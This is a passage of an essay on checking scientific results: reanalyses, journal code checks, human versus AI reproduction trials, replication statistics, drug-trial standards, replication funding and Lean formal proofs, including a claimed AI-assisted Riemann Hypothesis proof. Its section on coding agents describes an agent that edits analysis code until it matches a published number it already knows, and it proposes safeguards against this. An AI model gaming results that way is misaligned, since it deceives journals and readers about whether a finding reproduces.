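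Aczel and colleagues looked for signs that the results differed because some analysts lacked skill, and found none. Analysts who rated their own expertise higher did not agree with the original conclusion more often. When other researchers graded a subset of the reanalyses, those judged to be of medium quality supported the original conclusion somewhat more often than the high-quality ones. Study design seemed to matter more. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, where analysts have more choices to make.

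The sample probably makes the literature look more reliable than it is, because the team left out studies whose data it could not get and those that failed an initial attempt at reproduction. But some analysts may have wanted to find something different from the published result, which could make the literature look less reliable.

An AI agent could usefully run hundreds of alternative analyses overnight. This would be closer to a multiverse analysis, in which one analyst tries every combination of the choices they can think of, than to 457 people making those choices separately. If the agent's model never generates the option of counting a rehabilitation ward as hospital, none of its analyses will include that option.

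### Journals that run the code before publication

The American Economic Association (AEA) checks papers before they are published, whereas SCORE checked them years afterward. In 2018 the AEA appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor. Under its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, the data editor runs reproducibility checks and verifies what authors state about their data. Authors who cannot publish their data must still disclose where it came from.

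The checks cover the code that prepares the data and the code that produces the tables and figures, and students do much of the work. More than 200 of them have helped verify nearly 3,000 manuscripts, according to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Data Editor*. The AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA Data Editing* counts 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, and most papers need no more than two rounds. Each report goes back to the authors with notes on what to improve, so a missing file is a routine fix before publication. If it were discovered five years later, it might look like misconduct.

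Published results seem to reproduce more often when journals require authors to share data and code. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, researchers reran the analyses in 110 articles from leading journals with this requirement, and more than 85% of the published claims came out as reported. Leading journals may also attract more careful authors, so the requirement may not be the only reason for the high rate.

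Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* that verification costs hundreds of dollars per study. Even at $300 each, checking every manuscript that the AEA's data editor has handled just once would cost more than $800,000. A large association with a limited number of papers can afford that, but Kong and colleagues report that one automated system produces a complete paper for roughly $15. At those prices, checking a paper costs twenty times as much as writing it, and the obvious response is to automate the check as well.

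### People against ChatGPT in 2024

Brodeur and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. They ran seven one-day events between February and November 2024, the first a pilot. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest let ChatGPT lead with as little guidance as possible.

Each team received a published social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, find coding errors, and propose and carry out up to two robustness checks. Every event included two studies with coding errors that the organisers knew about but had not made public. These errors were similar to the mistake in the hip study and included wrongly defined variables, badly merged datasets and code that did not do what the article described.

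The human-only teams reproduced 94% of their results and the AI-assisted teams 91%, a difference too small to mean much. The AI-led teams reproduced 37% and took longer.

*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that human-only teams found 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams. The AI-assisted teams, which used ChatGPT, therefore reproduced the published numbers about as often as human-only teams but missed more of the major errors behind them. They may have trusted ChatGPT too much, as people in other studies have trusted AI assistants, but the trial can't establish the reason.

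The tasks depended little on each other. A team could score full marks on the first task, reproducing the result, without correcting an error. A journal that automated only that task could report an excellent pass rate and still miss the errors.

Participants were unpaid and became co-authors however well they did, so all three groups may have worked less hard than paid checkers would. The larger problem is that the AI models were already old when the journal version appeared in May 2026, 18 months after the last event. Brodeur and colleagues say the 37% is probably a lower bound on what AI can do.

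### Coding agents in 2026

The AI-led teams in 2024 were guiding a chatbot. Current coding agents run code themselves, install missing libraries, read error messages and try again, which covers much of the tedious work that took Bourne seven weeks. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a systematically selected set of social science papers. Its researchers built the set for this test because earlier benchmarks had reused collections assembled for other purposes.

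Other systems focus on particular parts of the job. *PaperRepro* (2026) divides the assessment of a paper into two stages and shares the work among several agents, which have to keep track of many scripts, logs and intermediate files. It reports the best overall performance so far on REPRO-Bench, one of the earlier benchmarks. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested whether AI tools could repair the kind of faults that stop people from re-running old code, using realistic examples planted in studies that had reproduced perfectly. One of its methods used ordinary coding agents that edit the code and re-run it until it works.

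The 37% is therefore not a reliable measure of today's AI. A high score on a reproduction benchmark would not show that agents can replace the human-only teams either, because it would cover only the first of the trial's three tasks. An editor would also want to know how many undisclosed errors an agent finds in code that runs without problems, and how often it reports errors that don't exist.

An agent that can edit the code to repair it, and knows that the answer should be 1.5 days, can keep making changes until it gets 1.5 days, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A journal could guard against this by hiding the published results from the agent and having a separate program make the comparison. The journal should also keep a list of every edit, to distinguish harmless fixes, such as correcting a file path, from edits that could change the result, such as adding a rule for excluding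 patients.

In a more demanding test, the agent doesn't get the original code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), as its title suggests, concerns agents that write the analysis from the paper. Such an agent would have to decide for itself when a hip patient has gone home. If it treated the rehabilitation ward as part of the hospital, it would get 0.7 days, and the mismatch would point to a mistake that rerunning the original code can't reveal.

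Writing fresh code from a paper's description produces many false alarms. When SCORE's human analysts had to rebuild a dataset from the description in the paper, they matched the published numbers precisely only 11% of the time, and vague descriptions could account for many of the failures. Somebody competent would have to work out which mismatches matter. A sensible journal might rerun the original code for every paper and write fresh code for those on which a lot depends.

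### The jobs that re-running can do

Re-running a published analysis removes the need for someone to vouch that the published number comes from the data. Readers still have to take the authors' word for the data itself, and a rerun doesn't assure them that the code does what the paper describes. Vilhuber (2022), whose office has probably examined more replication packages than any other, concedes that they "may be reproducible, but wrong".

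It is not rare for a result to be reproducible even though the code behind it contains errors. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, an earlier version of the study of 110 articles, reported that over 85% of results were fully reproducible but that about a quarter of the studies had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing packages. Code written by AI can have the same fault. Kong and colleagues point out that it can run without raising an error while implementing the wrong algorithm.

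The SCORE programme provides little evidence that an easy rerun predicts which findings would survive harder tests, which limits the rerun's value. The Center for Open Science reports that the programme's measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

Re-running helps more with explaining, which could matter a great deal for papers that no person fully understands. Answering the letter about the rehabilitation ward no longer depends on the statistician. Anyone with the package can change one line, run it again and see the saving fall to 0.7 days, even if the statistician has retired or was an AI agent that its developer has since withdrawn. The code shows how the analysis treated those patients but not why, so the reader may still be unable to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice.

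Correcting the paper still takes a person with authority over it. Before publication, the AEA's data editor can hold up acceptance until the authors fix the package. After publication, an outsider can send the journal the figure of 0.7 days and the code that produced it, but an editor has to decide to act on them. Rerunning an analysis doesn't change who imposes sanctions or awards compensation, though it can give them evidence, such as a number in the paper that didn't come from the code.

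## Repeating studies on new data

Unlike a rerun, a replication uses data that the first team did not use, either newly collected or already existing. It also costs far more than a rerun, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much one more result should change what people believe.

### What one success is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lets us estimate what share of positive findings are true if we assume a few numbers. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims and 100 of them are true, a prior probability of 10%. Their studies have 80% power, which means they detect a real effect 80% of the time, so they detect 80 of the 100 true claims. The studies also have a false-positive rate of 5%, so they report an effect for 45 of the 900 false claims. Of the 125 positive findings, 80, or 64%, are true.

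An independent team repeats all 125 studies with larger samples and 90% power. On average it confirms 72 of the true findings and 2.25 of the false ones, so a finding that passes both tests is true about 97% of the time. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × power ÷ false-positive rate

The odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 9. A positive first study multiplies them by 16 and a successful replication by 18, which brings them to 32 to 1. A failed replication is less decisive. About 51 findings fail to replicate, and 8 of them are true, so a claim that fails once still has a 16% chance of being right.

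Nobody knows the true prior in most fields. The 5% false positive rate is also optimistic, because it holds only if researchers choose one analysis in advance and report it whatever it shows. According to the blog Replication Index, Simmons and others showed in 2011 that widely used practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked, can push the rate above 50% in some scenarios. The table shows how the worked example changes when its assumptions fail one at a time.

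| What goes wrong | True after the first positive result | True after a successful replication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 97% |
| The first team has a 50% false-positive rate | 15% | 76% |
| Both teams have a 50% false-positive rate | 15% | 24% |
| Five teams attempt the replication and journals publish only successes | 64% | 89% |
| 20 of the 45 false findings come from a flaw that the replication repeats | 64% | 79% |

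A replicating team that fixes its analysis in advance can repair much of the damage done by a careless first team, but it can do little about a flaw both teams share. For example, a foreign team that also ignores how fit the hip patients were will probably find that early walkers save time too. If such flawed findings replicate as reliably as true ones, the share of true findings in the last row never rises above 80%, however many teams repeat the work. AI checkers built on one model can also share a flaw. A trial that randomly assigned patients to walk early or late would be more useful than several more repeats of the original design.

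### Half the papers, and smaller effects

SCORE, the DARPA programme that also supplied the reruns and reanalyses described earlier, has produced the broadest evidence on repeating studies with new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) began with 1,500 eligible papers and looked for teams with the skills to repeat them. Teams used the original materials where they could. Independent reviewers, and an original author if one agreed, examined each plan before the team registered it publicly and started work. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, which contained 274 claims.

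Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual test, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49.3% if each paper counts once. In nearly 10% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in a different direction or pattern from the original. The median replication had over 99% power to detect an effect of the original size, so small samples don't explain the failures.

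The effects were also smaller in the replications. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so a typical cause that had seemed to account for about 6% of the variation in an outcome now accounted for 1%. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they replicated only positive results, and a study is more likely to reach significance when chance has exaggerated its effect. In a subsample of 200 papers, they estimated that about 90% of all reported results were significant, so published results already tend to be exaggerated before anyone chooses which ones to replicate.

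The worked example implies that 59% of positive findings would replicate, which is close to SCORE's rate. But many other combinations of priors and biases would give a similar figure, so the rate alone isn't enough to determine how many published claims are true. The sample was also no longer random by the end, because teams took on studies they could afford and knew how to do. Psychology made up about 25% of eligible papers but 35% of completed ones.

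### Thirteen pass marks

Tyner and colleagues applied twelve other definitions of success. Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%, although not every definition suited every study.

For example, suppose the team abroad repeats the hip study with 1,500 patients and finds a saving of 0.7 days, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.5 to 0.9. The replication succeeds by the usual test because the saving is significant and in the right direction. It fails the strictest of the thirteen tests, which requires the original saving of 1.5 days to fall inside the new interval. The most lenient test pools both studies and requires the combined effect to be significant. The pooled saving is about 1.1 days, which passes easily.

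The pooled test would pass the claim even if the new patients had saved no time, because the first study's 1.5 days would still pull the average up to about 0.7 days, well clear of zero. That makes sense if the original is an unbiased estimate that deserves its full weight, but very little sense if it was published only because it was significant. The strictest test has the opposite fault, because it would fail a replication that found a saving of 2.5 days, even though a larger saving is better for the hospital.

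Authors whose reputation or publication depended on a replication would therefore have good reason to dispute any single pass mark. They could also dispute whether the new study tested the same claim. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of Obama was supposed to matter.

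Whoever repeats a study should choose the criterion for a successful replication before the data arrive and base it on the decision that depends on the claim. A psychologist testing a theory may care only whether an effect exists, while a hospital manager has to know its size.

### Predicting which claims will hold

A field could make better use of a small replication budget if it knew which claims were doubtful. SCORE used two methods to collect people's forecasts on about 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets linked to replication outcomes, and the organisers treated the price as a probability. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim using a set procedure, and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically.

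Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked forecasts from prediction markets and groups against 37 well-powered replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The Center for Open Science has publicised figures of 76% and 78%, but these come from the best-performing measure for each method, and picking the best measure afterwards overstates their accuracy. The lower figures are also more consistent with earlier results, since Twardy (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, reported 73% for four earlier sets of markets covering 103 replications.

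The three AI systems that SCORE funded did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three failed to tell claims that would replicate from claims that wouldn't. The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to public competition. It ranked entrants by Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and anyone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

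None of the 10 teams in the first round beat 0.25, and all 15 in the second did. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 8 of 15 did in the third. Claims the teams rated in the top fifth replicated 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those in the bottom fifth. The third round had only 41 claims, drawn from research on health behaviour instead of SCORE. The change of field may make it the most realistic of the three, since a forecaster of new science will often face fields it was not trained on.

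The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* set consistent scores below 0.20 as the standard for practical use. Even a forecaster that met this standard would be better suited to choosing which claims to replicate than to replacing replication. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) also proposes using forecasts to choose what to replicate. A journal that rejected the bottom fifth of claims in round three would have rejected many that replicated. And if forecasts decided publication, developers of paper-writing systems could train them to produce the features that the forecaster rated highly.

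### Experiments that nobody could finish

Earlier projects produced similar rates. As Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times, a team that repeated 100 psychology papers in the early 2010s matched the original results 39% of the time, and fewer than half the results from 50 cancer biology experiments held up. In 2025, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on common types of biomedical experiment repeated by more than 50 laboratories. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the initiative applied.

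The cancer project planned 193 experiments from 53 papers. Its organisers found that none was described in enough detail to repeat without asking the authors, and many authors gave little or no help. If the unfinished experiments count, the project confirmed at most one in eight of the results it set out to test. The Brazilian teams got valid results for only 47 of their 60 planned experiments.

Such gaps should be less common in automated science, because a robot needs written instructions for every volume and temperature before it can start. Another laboratory would still have to discover conditions that nobody thought to record, such as a contaminated batch of cells.

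Costs are hard to compare. The cancer project cost about $2 million over eight years, or roughly $40,000 per completed experiment, but that figure includes money spent on experiments it abandoned. Volunteers did much of the work in the psychology project, so its budget understates what a paid team would charge.

### Replication as a condition of acceptance

Some fields require replication. Since the 1960s the FDA has normally expected two successful trials before approving a drug. Eyewire's *FDA Officially Shifts to One Trial Standard for New Drug Approvals* describes this standard as protection against a trial that succeeds by chance. At the usual statistical threshold, an ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The protection is weaker if a company can run six trials and rely on the best two. The same company also usually designs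 and pays for both trials, so both can contain the same mistakes.

The FDA is phasing out its two-trial standard. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, and BioPharma Dive notes that many recent drugs were approved this way. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then a senior deputy, announced that one trial would become the default. According to AJMC, the change mainly affects drugs for common diseases, because drugs for cancer and rare diseases were already often approved on one trial.

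Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the draft guidance that followed in June, on which the agency took comments until 22 September. The draft leaves the statute and regulations unchanged. Confirmatory evidence could come from trials of the same drug in a related disease, from other drugs in its class, or from records of how the disease progresses without treatment. The FDA wants this evidence to be strong enough to substitute for a second trial.

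A positive second trial with 90% power and a 1-in-40 false-positive rate multiplies the odds that a drug works by 36, and few patient registries could provide evidence that strong. The FDA proposes to adjust the threshold for evidence to the prior probability that the drug works. A single trial at the usual threshold may not be enough for a drug that was unlikely to work, while a weaker result may be enough for a drug with strong prior support. This follows from Bayes' rule and seems right, but reviewers would have to take care not to count knowledge about related drugs twice, first in setting the prior and then as confirmation.

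Genetics adopted stricter standards of evidence. For years researchers published links between a plausible gene and depression or some other condition, and most of these links did not hold up. Modern studies scan the whole genome, which amounts to about a million independent tests, so they divide the usual P value threshold of 0.05 by a million and require a value below 0.00000005. Leading journals also came to expect researchers to find the same link in a separate sample of people. Geneticists can usually do this because many research groups hold comparable data and have agreed to share them.

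Particle physicists plan for a second test from the start. Two teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, run separate detectors of different design, called ATLAS and CMS, and both announced evidence for the Higgs boson in 2012. They depend on the same accelerator and much of the same theory, so they are not fully independent. A second instrument can still be valuable. In 2011 the OPERA team in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. A neighbouring detector timed neutrinos from the same source and recorded nothing unusual, and the OPERA team traced part of its error to a badly connected cable.

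Jeffrey Mogil and Malcolm Macleod proposed a general rule for animal research in a 2017 comment in Nature, "No publication without confirmation". Scientists would explore freely in the first part of a project, with less emphasis on statistical tests. Before the paper was published, an independent laboratory would test its central claim in a larger study with a stricter statistical threshold. Readers would see the result and its replication together, and a failed replication would be easier to accept because nobody would have built a career on the claim yet.

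Mogil and Macleod's rule requiring independent confirmation would slow publication and favour rich laboratories. It would also help with a problem they were not writing about, which is that AI pipelines produce papers very cheaply. Operators who had to pay for this confirmation would have a reason to submit only the claims worth confirming.

Drug companies, geneticists and physicists accept the extra work of repeating studies because somebody can refuse their results and because the reward for acceptance is large. Neither is true for most academic authors. They can take a paper that one journal rejects to another, so if only a few leading journals required confirmation, authors might publish unconfirmed claims elsewhere.

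### Public money for replication

Funders can pay for replications that no author wants to pay for. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has started small, with a 2024 scheme that offered $50,000 per study. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* objected that the scheme seemed open only to people repeating their own work. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026), a presentation on the agency's next plan, lists eight replication projects that one contract research firm completed under earlier schemes. The agency has also awarded prizes from a fund of $850,000, partly for ideas about what to replicate. In April 2026 it encouraged grant applicants to work on replicability, but the notice was expressly not an offer of funding.

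NIH's new plan, *R3PEATS* (2026), is much larger and proposes $161.7 million over five years, including $74.4 million for four replication centres. Researchers outside the programme would suggest studies, and a committee of external experts would choose among them by feasibility and likely impact. The centres would set the criteria for success in advance for each experiment, which answers part of the objection to a single pass mark. The plan went to an NIH advisory council for a vote in May 2026. The centres would spend the first year planning and begin replications in the 2028 fiscal year.

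At $50,000 each, the centres' entire budget would buy fewer than 1,500 replications. Scientists produce more than 10 million studies and other publications a year, by Zimmer's count, so the choice of claims matters more than the size of the grant. A claim with a 64% chance of being true is a good candidate, because one replication will raise that to 97% if it succeeds or lower it to 16% if it fails. A claim at 97% would still be at 77% after a failed replication, and few people would change their plans because of that. The committee should also ask who is about to act on the claim. If forty hospitals plan to hire weekend physiotherapists because of the hip study, a replication could save them far more than it costs, and they might reasonably share the cost.

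Choosing studies by feasibility is riskier because it steers money towards cheap experiments, as it did in SCORE. Setting aside some of the budget for claims drawn at random would produce an unbiased estimate of how often a field's claims are right, and every author would have some chance of being checked.

Money alone may not attract enough people to do the work. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell failed to reproduce the results of an AI paper, and a journal rejected her report for lack of novelty. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, plans a journal for replications. Jeremy Berg, who once ran one of the agency's institutes, called Bhattacharya's plans "painfully naïve". He told Zimmer that they would need expensive commitments over many years, and that more places to publish would not alone make universities reward replication when they hire. Universities can change how they hire without a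 grant, but they seem not to have done so despite more than a decade of replication failures.

### One-off events and robotic laboratories

Scientists cannot repeat a supernova or an epidemic, but they can arrange for several instruments to watch the same event. When a star exploded in 1987, detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union each recorded a few of its neutrinos, so no single team had to vouch for the signal. If an event leaves physical remains, other researchers can check the findings later. Archaeologists dated a camp at Monte Verde in Chile to about 14,500 years ago. Almost 50 years after the discovery, an independent team re-examined the site and dated it to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute the new dates.

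Where neither is possible, as with a patient's unusual reaction to a drug, readers can rely only on the record and the people who made it. Barring such reports would mean missing early warnings. A journal could publish them as unconfirmed and ask for stronger evidence than usual of where the data came from, such as raw readings with the instrument's digital signature.

Robots could make ordinary laboratory replications cheaper. In 2022 a team that included King reported using Eve, a successor to his robot Adam, to test findings from breast cancer research. The team started with more than 12,000 papers, used software to help narrow them to 74, and replicated the results of 22. The experiments suited a robot well because they all measured how a drug changed the activity of genes in cultured cells, and the same procedures could be used for many papers.

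Such a laboratory saves labour, but it still has to buy cells and chemicals, and someone has to work out why a result differs. It would not help with clinical research such as the hip study. It also saves labour on original experiments, so a field that buys robots may produce new claims faster than it tests old ones unless it reserves some of the robots' time for replication.

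## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics

Testing a theorem doesn't require new patients or cells, because its proof contains the reasons for believing it. In principle, a reader can check the proof without trusting the author. In practice, most proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, and Guu (2026) points out in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that only a few experts may be able to follow the details of the longest proofs.

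In formal verification, a computer checks the proof. Much of this work now uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). According to the same presentation, Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, challenged others in 2020 to formalise one of his theorems. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had small doubts about it.

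### From statement to kernel

A user begins with a formal statement, which is the claim in a form precise enough for a computer, and then supplies a proof. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. The letters p and q stand for any two claims, h is an assumed proof that both are true, and the conclusion is "q and p". The second line is the proof term, which builds a proof of the conclusion from h. It joins the right half of h, which proves q, and the left half, which proves p, in that order.

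The kernel, the small program that checks every inference, then works out what the term proves. `And.intro` turns proofs of two claims into a proof of both, so this term proves "q and p". This matches the conclusion in the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the two halves were swapped, the term would prove "p and q" and the kernel would reject it, although a human referee would probably let the mistake pass.

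Long proofs work the same way, but people rarely write their terms by hand. They write short commands, or have an AI model write them, and Lean expands the commands into a term. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. An AI model can therefore submit many bad proofs without doing harm, provided the kernel rejects them all.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which are claims that the system accepts without proof. *Hilbert functions over the exterior algebra and f-vectors in higher rank III* (2026) lists Mathlib's three axioms as propositional extensionality, choice and the soundness of quotients. Roughly, the first lets a mathematician treat two claims as equal if each implies the other. The second lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets them treat things as equal once a rule has grouped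 them together, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind any theorem.

A Lean user who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls this a charming feature, and it is useful because other people can build on the unproved claim in the meantime. The gap shows up in the list of axioms, so nobody can easily pass off an unfinished proof as finished.

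### What a passing check leaves open

If the kernel works, a theorem that passes really does follow from the axioms. Four doubts remain:

1. The formal statement may not mean what people take it to mean. This is the specification gap.
2. Extra assumptions may have entered along the way.
3. The checker may have a bug.
4. The readable paper may not match the proof that the computer checked.

Lean also accepts this theorem:

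```
theorem seventeen (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 17 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The theorem that every `Nat` n with n < 0 equals 17 is true only because no number meets the condition. `Nat` means the natural numbers, which start at 0, and when no number meets a condition, any claim about all the numbers that meet it is true. A reader can see the problem at once in this example, but in a large library the impossible condition could be several files away from the theorem that depends on it.

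A definition's name does not guarantee its meaning. Guu imagines a library that defines `IsPrime` to mean "prime and greater than 3". The library could contain a correct proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but a reader who trusted the name would wrongly apply the result to 2 and 3. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, which addresses people who think they have solved a famous problem, similarly warns that anyone can write down a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Mathlib contains maintainer-checked statements of several famous conjectures.

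The size of the gap depends on the statement and its definitions, and little on the length of the proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and about 14 million lines. Guu points out that the theorem's statement involves only positive integers, addition, equality and powers, so anyone who reads Lean can inspect it quickly. His own project formalised the Moonshine Conjecture, which connects a function from the theory of curves to the Monster, an enormous symmetry group. His theorem takes three lines to state, but a reader has to follow definitions through two large libraries by different teams to know that `MonsterGroup` means the Monster.

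AI can help find formal statements that don't match the conjectures they are meant to express. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model translated each Lean statement back into English, with instructions to preserve any departure from the intended meaning rather than correct it, and another compared the translation with the original conjecture. In an earlier draft, this check caught one statement in which a missing change of scale would have made a condition vacuous, and another that had lost part of its conclusion. The check can still fail if both models misread a definition in the same way.

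A theorem's list of axioms doesn't reveal every assumption. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) ran `#print axioms` on all 110 of its theorems and found only the three standard axioms. But some of the results depend on consequences of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which had no accepted proof, and the theorem statements include those consequences as conditions. This is legitimate and the paper discloses it, but a reader who checked only the axioms would have missed it.

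Some authors now show how their papers correspond to the formal proofs. *Hilbert functions over the exterior algebra and f-vectors in higher rank III* uses margin marks to distinguish results Lean has fully checked from those it has checked only in part, under an assumption, or not at all. *Linear forms in logarithms of rational numbers* (2026) matches parts of its argument to named files and notes where the text follows the formal proof instead of a more usual approach.

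In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The human author read the main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, checked the main definitions and statements in Lean, and left the technical details to the machine check. This division of work seems sensible because the human author's signature covers the part that Lean can't check, and a person can honestly vouch for that part.

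### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

The most famous test of this arrangement concerns a conjecture Bernhard Riemann made in 1859 about the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that those other points all have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single line in the complex plane.

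The formal statement existed before the proof did. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on the project that put it into Mathlib. In a list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics, the hypothesis takes up one line of code:

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to replace `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts it at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at five seconds per line would take a person about twelve years of full-time work.

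Alpöge published the code with a four-page note but no conventional paper. In the note he acknowledged that he had not mastered some of the mathematics, in particular higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes a footnote in which he warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". His employer floated on the stock market that week, so checks by outsiders mattered more than usual.

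Those checks took about a day. Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities ran some of them, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran his own and published a log.

| Doubt | Check | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code build? | Compile all 175,187 modules | Dozens of people, including Sutherland | No errors |
| Is it the right statement? | Compare it with Mathlib's statement, using two independent tools | The communities; Sutherland with one tool | It matches |
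| Did extra assumptions enter? | List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Sutherland | Only the standard three |
| Is the checker sound? | Run separately written checkers, among them nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | The communities and Sutherland | All accepted the proof |
| Does the paper match? | None | Nobody | There was no full paper to compare |

The count of people who rebuilt the code comes from unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Once the proof was in a suitable form, checking it took about 28 minutes with nanoda and just over three with con-leche, according to HeadTopics. Five modules at first hit lean4lean's step limit, and passed when Sutherland raised it. He also checked whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to expose a faulty definition.

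Mint (2026) describes two further precautions. The certifiers ran the checkers on an inert export, so that the checkers were isolated from any malicious code in the original files. Two of their checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

On 21 November the two communities announced their conclusion "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Some extra checks were still running the next day, including a second pass over the whole export by Lean's official kernel, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The release also proves the hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof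 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the joint certification as covering only the classical version.

People still had to judge and announce that the code stated Riemann's conjecture, because no program can certify that. Mint names the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative as the endorsers, so the sign-off came from institutions. They put their reputations behind the statement and the checks, but not the ideas in the proof, and nobody seems able to answer for all of those ideas.

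Lean users were already considering such a case in December 2025, when Rute (2025) argued in a discussion that if they wanted outsiders to use Lean to show that the outsiders' proofs were correct, they needed to offer good guidance. The November checks come close to a worked example of such guidance. However, they drew on the volunteer effort that the most famous problem in mathematics attracts, and dozens of people can't be expected to rebuild the code for a lesser theorem over a weekend.

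The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, works far more slowly. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk. IBTimes Australia reported on 2 December that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete.

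The two-year rule gives readers time to find a wrong step. Here the checkers can probably detect wrong steps more reliably than readers could, so the wait would mainly give people time to understand the argument and find faults in the checkers. That may still justify waiting two years, since the prize would be very hard to withdraw afterwards.

The result may also have something like a replication. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete human-written proof on the same day as Alpöge, after almost twelve years of work. Understanding AI puts the draft at 900 pages. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes at length. Masullo's proof takes a completely different approach, and if it holds up, mathematicians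 will have a second reason to believe the result, one that doesn't depend on Lean or Claude.

### A false result that passed two checkers

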